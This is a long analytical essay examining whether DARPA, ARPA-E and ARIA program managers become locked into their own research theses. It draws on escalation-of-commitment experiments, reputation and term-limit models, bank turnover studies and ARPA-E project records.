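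The evidence for variety is a little stronger, because BEEST's portfolio is documented and a manager who cared only about one chemistry would not have chosen it. But BEEST is only one program, and in the interviews staff described what they thought they should do. Measuring the effect of personal taste would require many more decisions from each manager, across several programs, than ARPA-E's managers had made by 2015. The data also don't include the technical approach of each proposal, so they can't show whether managers chose a narrower or wider range of approaches than reviewers would have.

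Even a varied program stays within limits that its manager set. All of BEEST's teams were trying to build an electric-car battery that stored more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram and cost no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour. Funding several chemistries protects the agency if one fails and lets the manager move money to the others, but it doesn't test whether the targets were right.

For the same reason, a manager's independence from reviewers is a poor guide to how that manager would treat evidence against the thesis. The reviewers judged proposals against goals the manager had already chosen. A low score could reflect doubts about the team, the budget or the whole approach, and the score alone doesn't show which. A manager who funds a proposal that two out of three reviewers dislike may be unusually curious, or too sure of the thesis to consider their doubts. The reviews were also done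 before the research began, when the manager had no results to explain away. A better test at the selection stage would be how managers treated applicants who suspected that the thesis was wrong and offered to check it, but the scores don't show whether there were any such applicants or who they were.

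## Why authors of a thesis may find it harder to abandon

The worry about authorship concerns what managers do after they have chosen the teams, once results start to arrive. It rests on four premises:

1. Agencies choose managers for an idea, and the managers come to identify with it.
2. People who are responsible for a choice put more into it after bad news than other people would.
3. The manager who wrote the thesis also judges the evidence for it.
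4. Few people have both the knowledge and the standing to contradict that manager.

A manager's reluctance to abandon a thesis would do little harm if someone else read the results and could act on them, so the argument depends on how the agencies work as well as on psychology.

### Choosing managers for their ideas

DARPA told applicants on its recruiting page in January 2009 that its most successful managers had been "passionately committed to their programs' goals". Joshua Elliott told Statecraft that the agency traditionally looked for candidates with big ideas, "a fire under them" and the ability to communicate. Management experience mattered little, since many recruits were academics who had none.

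The recruiting text is weaker evidence than it looks. It describes managers who succeeded and leaves out any who were just as committed to an idea that failed. It also praises commitment to goals, and a manager who cares most about the goal has a good reason to drop an approach that isn't achieving it.

Elliott's estimate that nine in ten new managers modify or drop the idea they first pitched counts more directly against the premise that people find their own thesis harder to abandon. Managers that attached to an idea would not change or drop it within months of arriving. Elliott attributes the changes to the energy and ideas in the building, and the ASIST program grew partly out of conversations with psychologists about why some teams achieve more than their members would separately.

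But this is one manager's estimate, and it counts small modifications together with complete replacements. It also covers a period when changing an idea is easy, because the manager has no budget or performers yet and has promised the director nothing. Elliott recalls becoming "obsessed" with how people work in teams, so the replacement idea also had an enthusiastic author. Managers evidently let go of their first idea, but they may still cling to the one they finally win approval for. Elliott did not always do so, and later replaced the technology at the centre of one program while it was running.

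Managers may also depend less on one thesis than the word "author" suggests, because a manager with several programs can lose one and still have a good record. Elliott describes being spread too thin, with eight programs to manage and 14 technologies to hand over to users. Elliott also says that DARPA managers start thinking about the next program as soon as they have sold one.

### Putting in more after bad news

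The best-known evidence that responsibility makes people persist comes from Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). Staw gave 240 business students a case about a struggling company. Some of them played an executive who had to give $10 million of extra research money to one of two divisions. Half of these students then learned that, over the next five years, the division they had chosen declined while the other recovered, and half learned the opposite. Finally, they split $20 million between the two divisions as they liked. The remaining students made only this last decision, after reading that someone else had made the first.

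Students who had chosen which division to fund first later gave it an average of $13.0 million if it had done badly and $9.2 million if it had done well. The gap was smaller among students who had inherited the choice. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) object in *Escalation Bias* that the students did not have enough information to judge which division would use the money better. Nobody can therefore call the $13.0 million a mistake, since a division in trouble may need the money more. Comparing the two groups is more useful, because they had the same figures and differed only in who had made the first choice.

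Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Armstrong and colleagues ran seven versions of the experiment with 365 students, using decisions about advertising or product design. All the students had made the first choice themselves, and bad news did not lead them to put more money into it. Armstrong and colleagues also report that when Singer and Singer repeated the condition in which Staw's effect had been strongest, their 96 participants put 46% of the money into their first choice, compared with 65% for Staw's students.

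Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in the *Economics and Business Review* (2021), repeated Staw's case with 365 Polish speakers, about 50% more participants than Staw had. They found no sign that making the first choice affected how people invested later. People put more into whichever division was doing better. Unlike Staw, they did not ask the people who made the first choice to write down their reasons, so those people may have felt less responsible for it.

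Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) found a clear difference in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*. In their third experiment, with 164 students in Germany, those who had made the failing choice put a further €11.5 million into it, compared with €8.7 million for those who had not made it.

The figures below are shares of the second budget that people put back into the original choice.

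| Experiment | Comparison | Share put back |
|---|---|---|
| Staw | Choosers: after bad news, after good news | 65%, 46% |
| Armstrong and colleagues (average of seven) | Choosers: after bad news, after good news | 54%, 55% |
| Schultze and colleagues (third experiment) | After bad news: choosers, non-choosers | 57%, 43% |
| Białek and colleagues | Choosers, non-choosers | No significant difference |

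Other recent work is just as divided. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used the standard methods of experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when they had made the investment themselves and the news came with a financial loss. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw.

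The most cited meta-analysis, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), covers more than 160 studies. It found strong evidence that people escalate their commitment more when they have already spent more time and money. This does little to explain why an author would find a program harder to abandon than a substitute who took it over, because both would face the same past spending.

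Responsibility for a failing choice therefore makes people invest more in it under some conditions, but researchers do not yet know which. The effect may also come from preference rather than responsibility, because people who make a choice mostly like it, while those who inherit one include both supporters and doubters. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2008), in *Preference-based escalation*, ran two experiments to separate preference from responsibility. People who favoured the choice but had not made it persisted about as much as those who had made it, and responsibility had no effect beyond that of preference. In the truck-valve experiment by Biyalogorsky and colleagues, however, both belief and having made the decision seemed to matter.

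If Schulz-Hardt and colleagues are right, program managers persist with a thesis mostly because research agencies hire people who believe in it, whoever wrote it. An equally hopeful substitute who had not written the thesis would then persist nearly as much, so most of the persistence would not count as lock-in from authorship, though it would harm the agency just as much.

All of these experiments also differ greatly from a research program. Armstrong's students needed about 15 minutes, while a manager can spend 18 months designing a program. The extra work could strengthen the manager's attachment. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* describes an experiment in which people were more likely to persist after putting in effort, even though stopping would have wasted nothing. In a second experiment, a partner's effort also made people more likely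 to persist. A substitute who watched performers work hard for two years might therefore also find it difficult to stop their work.

There is also evidence from experienced people doing their own jobs, where the stakes are higher. Kelly and Milkman's *Escalation of Commitment* describes research on stock analysts who had made unusually extreme forecasts. When a company's quarterly results proved them wrong, they made even more extreme forecasts for the year, and their accuracy suffered. Professional basketball teams kept their top draft picks on court for longer than the players' performance justified, although coaches may have seen promise that the statistics missed.

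### Companies with one drug

A small drug company with a single promising product looks more like a research program. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) compares established companies with young ones that had not yet developed a drug successfully, using 235 cancer drugs that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. The young companies were more likely to move a drug from Phase I trials, which mainly test safety, to Phase II trials, which look for signs that it works. Their Phase II results were much less promising, and their drugs were less likely to reach Phase III or win approval. The pattern was stronger among young companies with large cash reserves. Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers of one-drug companies are reluctant to abandon their only viable candidate, at their shareholders' expense.

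A program manager has some of the same incentives. The program already has its money, the manager knows more than the people who supplied it, and giving up the thesis may leave the manager with no results from the job. But the drug corresponds to the thesis, or at least to its route, rather than to any one project. ARPA-E's managers told the National Academies that they could support roughly 20 projects, so they can drop several and still have a program. Giving up the thesis also doesn't put a manager out of work, whereas a company that abandons its only drug may have to close.

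The study also compares companies by how many alternatives they have, not by who chose the drug. A newly hired chief executive with the same single drug would have much the same reason to carry on. The finding therefore supports the idea that people persist when they have no alternative, but it doesn't show that authors persist more than their replacements. An agency could address the lack of alternatives by giving managers a second route from the start.

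### Persisting without self-deception

Managers may also keep going when they know the thesis is in trouble. In *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect*, Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut (1989) model a manager who has private information about how a project is going. Changing course would reveal that the first choice was a bad one and so lower other people's opinion of the manager's ability. The manager carries on if the harm to their reputation outweighs what they would gain from a better project.

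Suppose that half of an agency's managers are able, and that able managers pick a route that works 80% of the time, while the others do so 40% of the time. If every manager dropped a failing route, the director would conclude that a manager who changed course had a 25% chance of being able, and that one who stayed on course had a 67% chance. A manager with a failing route would therefore seem 42 percentage points more likely to be able by keeping quiet than by changing course. A wise director would come to expect this and stop treating steadiness as a sign of ability. But even if the director then gave every steady manager a 50% chance of being able, admitting failure would still halve that figure.

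Managers of high-risk research have less to lose by being honest. Suppose that able managers succeed only 20% of the time and the others 10%. There is then a 47% chance that a manager who changes course is able, because nearly everyone fails. The gain from keeping quiet shrinks from 42 points to 20. Elliott says that DARPA tries to tolerate failure and that if no programs fail, the agency isn't taking enough risks. If its leaders judge managers that way, DARPA has weakened the motive to keep quiet but not removed it, since a rare success is still impressive.

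The motive also depends on whether the manager can hide the failure. If the director sees the same test results, staying on course hides nothing. Managers can hide little when a test is public, as the attack on the HACMS helicopter was, and more when they brief the leadership once a year.

Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, model managers who want to look like fast learners. In the model, able managers get better private information, so they have reason to act on it more strongly. To seem able, new managers therefore make bolder changes than their information justifies. Later, they respond too little to new evidence, because a big change would suggest that their earlier information was poor. A program manager who behaved like this would oversell the thesis at the pitch and then underreact to the results. This would be true lock-in, because a substitute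 who had not made the pitch would be free to change course.

Both models assume that observers think less of people who change their minds, and some evidence supports this. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three experiments with 3,888 people, in which decision makers who escalated their commitment were trusted more and were in fact more trustworthy. That matters to managers who will need trust after they leave. Of the 16 ARPA-E managers who had left by May 2017, five went to universities and five to industry, where some of their former performers also work. A manager who drops a team's approach may look like an unreliable partner even if the manager is right about the science.

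### Who judges the results

Records largely establish that managers judge the evidence on their own theses. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) reports that even at ARPA-E, where the director has the final say, managers said they wanted to know the director would trust their recommendations to fund, redirect or terminate projects.

Schultze and colleagues tested how responsibility for a decision affects the way people handle evidence. In their third experiment, students learned that an earlier investment choice was failing, and could then choose four expert reports from a set of eight, half of which favoured putting in more money. Students who had made the failing choice themselves picked as balanced a set as the others. All the students then rated the reports for credibility, relevance and the expert's competence. Students who had not made the choice gave ratings similar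 to those collected beforehand from people with no stake in the decision, but the choosers' ratings favoured the reports that supported continuing. This bias was small, about 0.4 points on an 11-point scale, but it accounted for roughly a third of the extra money they put in. It appeared again in a fourth experiment, in which everyone received reports on both sides.

Kelly and Milkman say that decision makers actively look for information that confirms their choices. Schultze and colleagues found no such tendency in three experiments, and suggest that people who have just suffered a loss want to be fair, or at least to seem fair. A research manager might likewise read every report and visit every sceptical laboratory, yet slightly underrate the critics' work. This bias would be hard for the manager or an observer to notice.

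People can also overrate those they have backed. Kelly and Milkman describe supervisors in a large public organisation who inflated the ratings of clerical workers whose hiring or promotion they had supported. Program managers help choose the teams they later assess, so they could overrate them in the same way, but a manager who wants to protect the thesis may instead blame the team for a bad result.

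This bias matters less when the evidence leaves little room for judgment. Whether a battery stores 200 watt-hours per kilogram can be measured, but a manager deciding whether a late team still has a clear path to the objective has room to be generous. A separate test team, like the one in ASIST, also helps because the builders don't evaluate their own work. But Elliott chose that team and had set its question, and evaluators can show that an AI coach fails to help a team without being asked whether the whole approach is wrong.

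### Who could contradict the manager

Performers usually know the results best but, as Jackel warned, they are unlikely to contradict the person who funds them. The agency's leaders have the authority but see little of each program, and outside reviewers finish their work before the research starts. An independent scientist can publish a damaging criticism, but the manager can ignore it.

ARPA-E also has technical contractors, who help keep programs running when a manager leaves. They may know a program very well, but their job is to assist the manager, not to overrule the thesis. Each project also has an adviser on bringing the technology to market, who offers a different point of view but focuses on commercial prospects.

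Fellow managers are the best placed to object. All 32 that the National Academies' committee looked at had research doctorates, and none needed a colleague's grant. But they have their own programs to run, and a battery expert may be unable to tell whether a disappointing result in plant genetics is a temporary setback or a sign that the approach won't work.

### Criticism before and after approval

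ARPA-E's managers attack each other's proposals in a practice called "constructive confrontation", which the agency borrowed from Andy Grove, who ran the chip maker Intel. Critics need not fear reprisal, and colleagues are supposed to take criticism as an attempt to improve the idea. Nearly everyone the committee consulted mentioned the practice. Several former managers said the worst response to a first pitch is for nobody to challenge it.

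Colleagues continue to challenge managers to some extent after approval. Twice a month, all of ARPA-E's managers have to be in the office for Program Director Week, when they challenge each other and share lessons about running programs as well as designing them. Managers also expect the agency's director to criticise programs and projects. This is good evidence that people at ARPA-E can contradict a manager about the manager's own thesis. But it comes mainly from people who work or worked there, and their most specific accounts concern pitches for new programs. The committee doesn't describe a case in which colleagues talked a manager out of a thesis once the program was running.

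Early criticism can even backfire. Schultze and colleagues describe an experiment from 2010 in which people read comments on their choice before they received any bad news. Participants argued for the favourable comments and against the unfavourable ones, and those who did this more persisted longer once the losses began. A manager who has spent months answering objections may likewise have a reply ready when a result seems to confirm one. The parallel is loose, because ARPA-E's managers can change a proposal in response to criticism, while the people in the experiment could not change their choice.

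ARIA invites comment on its managers' ideas from outside researchers, who bring more specialised knowledge than the managers' colleagues have. Most of this happens before the agency has funded anyone, when changes are easier to make. Publishing a thesis lets outsiders compare it with the results later, but it also publicly identifies the manager with the thesis, which could make it harder to abandon. In the second effort experiment, people persisted more when they believed their partner could see their decisions, though the researchers had not predicted this. ARIA's quarterly reviews continue throughout a programme, but they cover each team's grant, not the thesis that all the teams share.

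DARPA's leaders also hear annual briefings while a program is running, and they can stop it. But they see the evidence largely as the manager presents it, and they had approved the program themselves. If responsibility makes people reluctant to give up, it may affect these leaders too. Kelly and Milkman report that groups are less likely than individuals to escalate their commitment, but go further when they do.

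Making people answer for their decisions is not a dependable cure either. FORRT's register entry for *Deescalation strategies*, an influential study of ways to reduce escalation, lists one attempt to replicate its findings on accountability, which failed. The researchers followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could, then tried again with a stronger form of accountability.

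Giving later decisions to someone who did not make the first one has better support, and Kelly and Milkman recommend it. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested the idea in a working organisation and found conditional support. Armstrong and colleagues add that the study found no escalation in the first place. Barton and colleagues thought this might be because the participants were used to making that kind of decision. ARPA-E formally separates the two roles by leaving terminations to the director, but a director who relies on the manager's account isn't making a fresh judgement.

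### Which premises hold up

The agencies' own rules and managers' accounts show that a thesis's author judges much of the evidence for it. They also show that agencies recruit people for their ideas, though Elliott's nine-in-ten estimate is a reason to doubt that managers identify with an idea from the start. The claim that few people can contradict the author fits DARPA better than ARPA-E, and for both agencies it relies on a few insiders' recollections.

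The claim that authors commit more to their thesis after bad news matters most to the argument and has the least direct support. It rests on analogy with students, stock analysts and drug companies, and the student experiments don't replicate reliably. The reputation models also give reason to expect this behaviour, but only where a manager can hide results or expects to lose respect by changing course. A manager is therefore most likely to get locked into a thesis when the program's results are ambiguous, leaders see little of them, and the manager has no other program to fall back on.

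## How a fixed term limits or strengthens commitment

The agencies argue that a fixed term stops managers from holding on to a bad idea for too long. ARIA said in April 2026 that time pressure forces its managers to cut failing projects and put more into promising ones. Kathleen Fisher, its chief executive, added that a time limit "accelerates your ambition and forces you to be decisive". DARPA managers wear ID badges that show the date their job ends. In an account of its culture, DARPA (2016) says that short tenure and constant rotation are probably its most distinctive features. One of its office directors put annual turnover at 25%.

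People who work under term limits often like them. Gerbi (2023), in *Building a Culture of Risk Taking*, says that the limits remove competition for promotion, so colleagues can discuss risks frankly. ARPA-E managers told the National Academies that having only a few years motivated them to work hard to find and support promising ideas. But most of this testimony is about effort and boldness, and a manager can work urgently on the wrong approach. ARIA's article gives no example of a manager who cut a project because time was short.

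DARPA also says that new managers arrive with "no established loyalty to program ideas or performers" and so feel free to change or cut parts of the programs they inherit. This implies that the managers they replace may have had such loyalty. If so, rotation limits how long lock-in lasts, but the deadline did not keep those managers from becoming locked in.

### The deadline effect

A deadline can also make a manager more reluctant to change course, because too little of the term remains for a new course to pay off. Suppose a program's current route produces results worth *v* a year. A new route would produce *w* a year, but only after a delay of *L* years in which the program produces nothing. The manager has *R* years left and counts only the results that arrive in that time. Staying is then worth *vR* and switching is worth *w*(*R* − *L*), so the manager switches only if

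*w*/*v* > *R*/(*R* − *L*).

If the delay is as long as the time left, no new route is good enough. The table shows how productive the new route has to be, as a multiple of the old route's productivity.

| Time left | New route takes a year to start | New route takes three months to start |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years (a long-term funder) | 1.11 | 1.03 |
| 3 years | 1.50 | 1.09 |
| 2 years | 2.00 | 1.14 |
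| 18 months | 3.00 | 1.20 |
| 1 year | Never worthwhile | 1.33 |
| 6 months | Never worthwhile | 2.00 |

A year is a reasonable guess for how long it takes to start a new route, since the application period alone for ARPA-E's open calls lasts about 90 to 120 days. Moving money between teams that already have contracts is much faster and may take only three months. With two years left, a manager would therefore move money to another team for a 14% improvement, but would start a new route only if it were twice as good.

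ARIA's claim is plausible for individual projects. When a project is producing almost nothing, any alternative that produces results before the manager leaves is better, and the manager has little time to waste. But the same manager may refuse to change the route that all the projects share, so a short term could make managers stop teams quickly while still being slow to give up the thesis.

Managers also tend to get bad news late in their terms. An ARPA-E manager who spent 18 months of a three-year term on the design has less than six months left at a project's first pass-or-fail point, early in its second year. Without a renewal, that manager could not gain from a switch that takes a year, however good the new route was. A DARPA manager with a four-year term and the same timetable would have nearly 18 months left, but would gain from the switch only if the new route were more than three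 times as good as the current one. Reid, the invented desalination manager with nine months to go, reasoned the same way.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The calculation assumes that research produces results steadily, but many programs build towards one final test. If the new route's test would come after the manager leaves, the manager gains nothing by switching, even with two years left. The deadline effect is therefore worse in these programs than the table shows.

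The effect is weaker if the old teams keep working while the new route starts up. If they work at half their usual output during a one-year delay, a manager with 18 months left needs a route that is twice as good, rather than three times as good. If they lose no output, any better route is worth starting as long as it delivers something before the manager leaves. Funding both at once requires spare money, which ARPA-E may not have. The agency sets aside the full cost of its projects at the start, often for three years, because its later budgets are uncertain.

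Faster contracts also help. According to Azoulay and colleagues, flexible contracting lets DARPA managers give researchers millions of dollars "practically overnight". A manager who already knows which team to fund could then cut the delay from a year to a few months. But a manager in a hurry may choose familiar people. *A Case Study on DARPA* (Yerger, 2024) argues that limited tenure can't remove the tendency to fund researchers one already trusts. Those researchers may be the ones who share the manager's thesis.

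Having written the thesis can add to the deadline effect. If the manager who wrote it overrates the old route by 20%, every figure in the table rises by 20%. With ten years left, the manager would want a new route to be 1.33 times as good as the old one before switching, instead of 1.11 times. With 18 months left, it would have to be 3.6 times as good instead of 3.

The most doubtful assumption is that managers care only about what happens before they leave. Even a weak concern for later results removes much of the deadline effect. Suppose a manager gives results after departure, up to year ten, a tenth of the weight of earlier ones. With 18 months left, the 8.5 years after departure count as 0.85 of a year, so the manager decides as if 2.35 years remained. A new route then has to be 1.74 times as good as the current one to justify switching, down from 3 times. With one year left, it has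 to be 2.11 times as good, whereas no route would justify switching if later results had no weight. If later results get a quarter of the weight, the thresholds fall to 1.38 with 18 months left and 1.44 with one year left.

Managers probably do care about what happens after they leave. William Regli, a deputy office director at DARPA, says people leave feeling they were "one of the bricklayers of the cathedral". ARIA expects its managers to return to their fields, where they will live with the results. Azoulay and colleagues note that the job has also launched prominent careers, including that of Arati Prabhakar, who later became DARPA's director. But a future employer may give credit only for what a manager can show on leaving. And a manager who plans to return to a laboratory that works on the old route has a personal reason to want that route to continue. Caring about the future weakens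 the deadline effect only if the manager wants the aim achieved, regardless of the route.

### What the delay costs the agency

An agency loses little from the deadline effect if the successor switches routes immediately. Suppose a manager has 18 months left, and a new route would produce twice as much per year as the old one after a start-up year with no output. Over ten years, switching now would produce 18 times the old route's annual output. Leaving the switch to the successor would produce 16.5 times that annual output, or about 8% less.

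In general, the agency loses (*w* − *v*)*R* by waiting, which is the extra output the new route would have added in the time the manager had left. A manager who counts only results within the term refuses to switch when *w*(*R* − *L*) is no more than *vR*, or equivalently, when (*w* − *v*)*R* is no more than *wL*. With a one-year delay, the agency therefore loses at most one year of the new route's output. Managers are most reluctant to switch at the end of a term, when the successor is about to arrive and the agency loses least by waiting.

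Replacing managers helps an agency move to a far better route, but it can leave the agency stuck when the alternative is only moderately better. A successor with a three-year term will switch only if the new route is at least 1.5 times as good as the old one, while a funder looking ten years ahead needs it to be only 1.11 times as good. If the new route is 1.3 times as good, no manager on a three-year term will choose it, no matter how many come and go. Over ten years, the agency would give up 1.7 years' worth of the old route's output.

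### Managers who can't be promoted or kept

Term limits may also remove a reason to hide failure. Justin Sanchez, who directed DARPA's Biological Technologies Office, said that people who get fired only for messing up will "do just enough not to mess up". *Inducing Leaders to Take Risky Decisions* (Aghion and Jackson, 2014) models a similar idea. An employer doesn't know whether a leader is competent and can influence the leader only by deciding whether to keep them. In each period the leader can play safe, which gains and reveals nothing, or take a risk that leads to either a gain or a loss. Leaders get hints about which risks to take, but the hints are useful only if the leader is competent.

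Suppose half of all leaders are competent, and that competent leaders' hints are right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. After one failed risk, the chance that a leader is competent falls to 29%. If the leader plays safe, it stays at 50%, and the employer has no reason to pay for a replacement who is no more likely to be competent. A leader who wants only to keep the job therefore plays safe.

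An employer can lose a lot if it can't commit in advance to a policy on dismissals. Aghion and Jackson show that when everyone acts only on current beliefs about the leader's competence, the employer does worse than it would by replacing every leader after one period, provided that constant replacement is worth its cost. A leader who is certain to leave has no job to protect and is free to take good risks. Longer terms save the cost of finding new leaders, but leaders are again tempted to play safe if the employer would dismiss someone who failed early. In a follow-up, *On Inducing Agents with Term Limits to Take Appropriate Risk*, Dutta and Yanni (2017) find that two-period limits help the employer considerably.

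In a research program, playing safe may mean sticking with the thesis, because dropping it amounts to admitting failure. A manager who will leave anyway has less to fear from that admission, so the model partly supports the agencies' claim. But the leader in the model cares only about staying in the job, while a program manager may still worry about what future colleagues and employers will think.

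The model also has no deadline effect, because each decision produces its results in the period when it is made. A term limit could therefore make managers more willing to admit that a thesis has failed without making them more willing to start a replacement.

An ARIA manager who hopes for a two-year extension has a job to protect, and so a reason to avoid admitting failure just before the agency decides. Once the extension is certain, the manager has more time to make a new route work. An agency that wants managers to be candid and to have time to change course should therefore settle extensions early, and not make them depend on whether the original thesis still looks viable.

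If a term limit makes managers more independent, they may use that independence to persist with their thesis. In *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability*, Smart and Sturm model politicians who choose policies closer to their own preferences because a term limit gives them less to gain from re-election. Voters can still benefit, because they find out sooner which politicians disagree with them and can vote those politicians out. But a program manager may well prefer to stick with the thesis, and an agency would get the same benefit as voters only if it used the extension decision to remove managers who were ignoring the evidence.

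### What successors do with inherited commitments

Banks offer some evidence on whether a new person undoes a predecessor's commitments. A bank with a bad loan can keep hoping for repayment, or it can admit the mistake by setting money aside for the loss or writing the loan off. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks for nine years to see whether senior executives' departures led banks to give up on problem loans. Executive turnover predicted larger provisions for losses and more write-offs, but neither of these predicted turnover, which makes it less likely that the banks replaced executives because of the bad loans.

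The finding fits the idea that people hold on to choices they are responsible for, and unlike the student experiments, it concerns real money. But some of the reasons executives leave, such as a change in the bank's strategy, could also lead to write-offs. Newcomers might also write off loans to make their later results look better, or because they don't know which borrowers will recover.

Sarkar studied government-owned Indian banks, where chiefs retire at a set age, which removes part of this problem. Across 79 retirements, the new chiefs raised provisions for bad loans, relative to income, by 8.5% in their first quarter. The extra provisions were mostly for loans that later went bad, so they were more than an accounting trick. Lending also fell by 7% in the year of the change, but not because the new chiefs ended loans that their predecessors had kept renewing to hide losses. Share prices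 dropped around the announcement of the new chiefs' results, although investors usually welcome a bank's honesty about its losses. Sarkar therefore attributes the changes to the new chiefs' caution.

If the same was true in California, a successor's write-offs are weaker evidence of the predecessor's lock-in than they seem. The Indian results don't settle whether it was, since state-owned banks may behave differently from private ones. They are relevant to the agencies' claim about deadlines, though, because the outgoing chiefs knew when they would retire, and the researchers found no change in the banks' policies during the final year. Knowing the date was not enough to make these chiefs deal with bad loans before they left, though they may have had fewer bad loans than their successors assumed.

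A new banker can also act faster, writing off a loan in the first quarter, while a new program manager who rejects a route has to spend perhaps a year setting up another. DARPA sees some benefit in the forgetting that turnover brings, because long-serving staff may treat an old failure as proof that something is impossible. It gives the example of stealth aircraft, which became feasible only after other researchers had developed new radar-absorbing materials and computerised flight controls. Yerger points out that turnover can also lead an agency to pay again for old ideas that will never work. A newcomer may have no loyalty to a bad thesis but may also not know why a predecessor rejected the alternative.

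### Changes of manager at ARPA-E

The most direct evidence comes from ARPA-E's records, which consultants analysed for the National Academies. About 70% of projects changed manager at least once, and the average was 0.89 changes per project. The consultants compared these projects with those that kept the same manager, controlling for organisation type, initial award size and planned length. They found no significant relationship between a change of manager and either early termination or the project's final status, which ARPA-E marks as green if the project is meeting its milestones and red if it has missed major ones. Projects that had changed manager were more likely to have filed a patent application.

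The National Academies' committee found no evidence that handovers harm projects. This result is much less informative about lock-in. If founders were protecting failing projects, their successors should have stopped more of them, but ARPA-E ended so few projects early (25 of the 440 in one count) that even a large difference would be hard to detect. Suppose that 70% of those 440 projects changed hands, and that 21 of the 25 terminations were among them. The termination rate would then be 6.8% for projects that changed hands and 3.0% for the others. The first rate is more than twice the second, but the difference would not be statistically significant in a standard test.

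Timing creates a bigger problem, because a project that ends early has less time to change hands. Suppose that in 40 of 140 projects, the managers stay to the end and stop 3. In the other 100, the founding managers stop 4 in the first half and then leave, and their successors stop 8 of the remaining 96. The successors are about twice as likely to stop a project as the founders they replaced. But the 4 projects those founders stopped never changed hands, so they are counted with the 40. That group has 7 terminations out of 44, or 16%, against 8% for the projects that changed manager, so the successors would wrongly appear half as likely to stop a project.

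Controlling for a project's planned length doesn't solve this, because the actual length is what matters and ARPA-E extended projects by half a year on average. The same problem affects the patent result, because a longer project has more time to change manager and to file an application. A new manager might bring useful contacts or push a team to patent its work, but the extra patents could also come from the extra time.

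The final status of a project is also a doubtful measure, because managers assign the colours themselves. One successor might mark a struggling project red when the founder would have rated it more generously. Another might rewrite an unrealistic milestone and then mark the project green. Both would have departed from the founder's judgement, but their effects would cancel out in the averages.

Successors also inherit a program that is hard to change. The founder has already set the targets, chosen the teams and agreed the milestones, and the agency has set the money aside. New managers at ARPA-E spend their first 12 to 18 months looking after inherited projects while they design their own program. A newcomer who doubts the founder's thesis may find it easier to let the projects finish and put new money elsewhere, which would end work on that thesis without terminating any project early.

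A fairer test would follow each project quarter by quarter to see whether terminations, budget changes and new milestones become more common just after a handover. It would include only managers who left because their term had run out. The same records could show whether managers become less willing to fund a new route as their departure approaches, while still moving money between existing teams.

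## Whether performers are cut for failing or for disagreeing

A manager who stops funding a team nearly always has a technical reason on file. The reason is usually genuine, because high-risk projects often run into trouble. But a team can also lose its funding because its results count against the manager's thesis, and the paperwork may look the same in both cases. A team is a challenger if its work casts doubt on the program's route or aim, and not only on the team's own project. Managers punish disagreement if challengers lose funding more often than other teams that have made the same technical progress.

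### Four ways to lose

Many people who doubt a program's premise probably never get into it. ARPA-E first asks applicants for a concept paper, a short summary of the proposed project, and it had received 10,227 of these by the end of 2015. According to the National Academies, the agency encouraged 19% of the applicants to write a full proposal and eventually chose about 5%. An applicant who doubted the premise would therefore most likely have been rejected at the first stage, based on a few pages.

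Even when a challenger wins funding, the manager may rewrite its milestones. The team then keeps its money but stops working on the awkward question. For example, a team that had planned a year of durability tests might have to build a bigger prototype instead.

The manager can also end the project early, or let the current phase finish and leave the team out of the next one. The second option draws less attention because nobody has to write down that the team failed.

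| How a challenger loses | What ARPA-E's records would contain |
|---|---|
| Never selected | The concept paper, and for a full proposal the reviewers' scores and comments |
| Milestones rewritten | The creation or deletion of a milestone, but often not a changed target or date |
| Ended early | The termination and the project's last rating |
| Not continued | Perhaps nothing unusual, because the project ended on schedule |

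Unlike cutting a single performer, closing a whole technical area removes supporters and critics alike, as when ARIA cancelled planned phases of Safeguarded AI. The manager may even be accepting the critics' arguments. The closure would look like retaliation only if the program's critics were concentrated in that area and the manager had no good technical reason to choose it.

### Green, yellow and red

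ARPA-E has the best records for studying this. Each quarter, the manager rates every project green, yellow or red on technical progress, cost, schedule and overall performance. Green means the project is on track, yellow means it has missed milestones but can recover, and red means it may not recover. In the data Goldstein and Kearney analysed for the National Academies, managers rated projects green overall in 55% of quarters, yellow in 38% and red in 7%. Most projects (61%) never had a red quarter, and 9% were green throughout.

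The table shows how often a project with one colour received each colour in the next quarter.

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

A red rating is serious but often temporary. If a project's chances depended only on its latest colour, about a quarter of red projects would be red a year later. That estimate is somewhat too hopeful, because the table includes only projects that received another rating, which leaves out any that the agency stopped straight after a red quarter.

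The agency has no rule that a certain number of red quarters ends a project. Some projects had several in a row, recovered and ran to their full term. The National Academies report describes this discretion as useful, since a fixed rule might force a manager to stop a good project because its lead researcher was ill for a few months. It also allows a manager to be patient with a team that believes in the thesis and strict with one that doubts it, without breaking any rule. The colours alone wouldn't reveal this, because the same manager chooses them.

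### How many projects ARPA-E ended early

ARPA-E ended 25 projects early, but the National Academies report gives inconsistent figures for how many projects those 25 were drawn from. It refers to "440 completed projects" in one place, but elsewhere it gives a total of 471 projects started by the end of 2015, of which only 234 had finished. The figure of 440 probably includes projects that were still in progress.

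The right denominator for finished projects is therefore 234, which gives a termination rate of 10.7%, not 5.7%. This rate may be too high, because projects that end early are overrepresented among those that have finished. A three-year project that began in 2014, for example, could be among the 234 only if it had ended early. Dividing by all 471 projects gives 5.3%, which is too low for the eventual rate, because the agency could still terminate some of the 237 that were running. The eventual rate for these projects was probably between the two.

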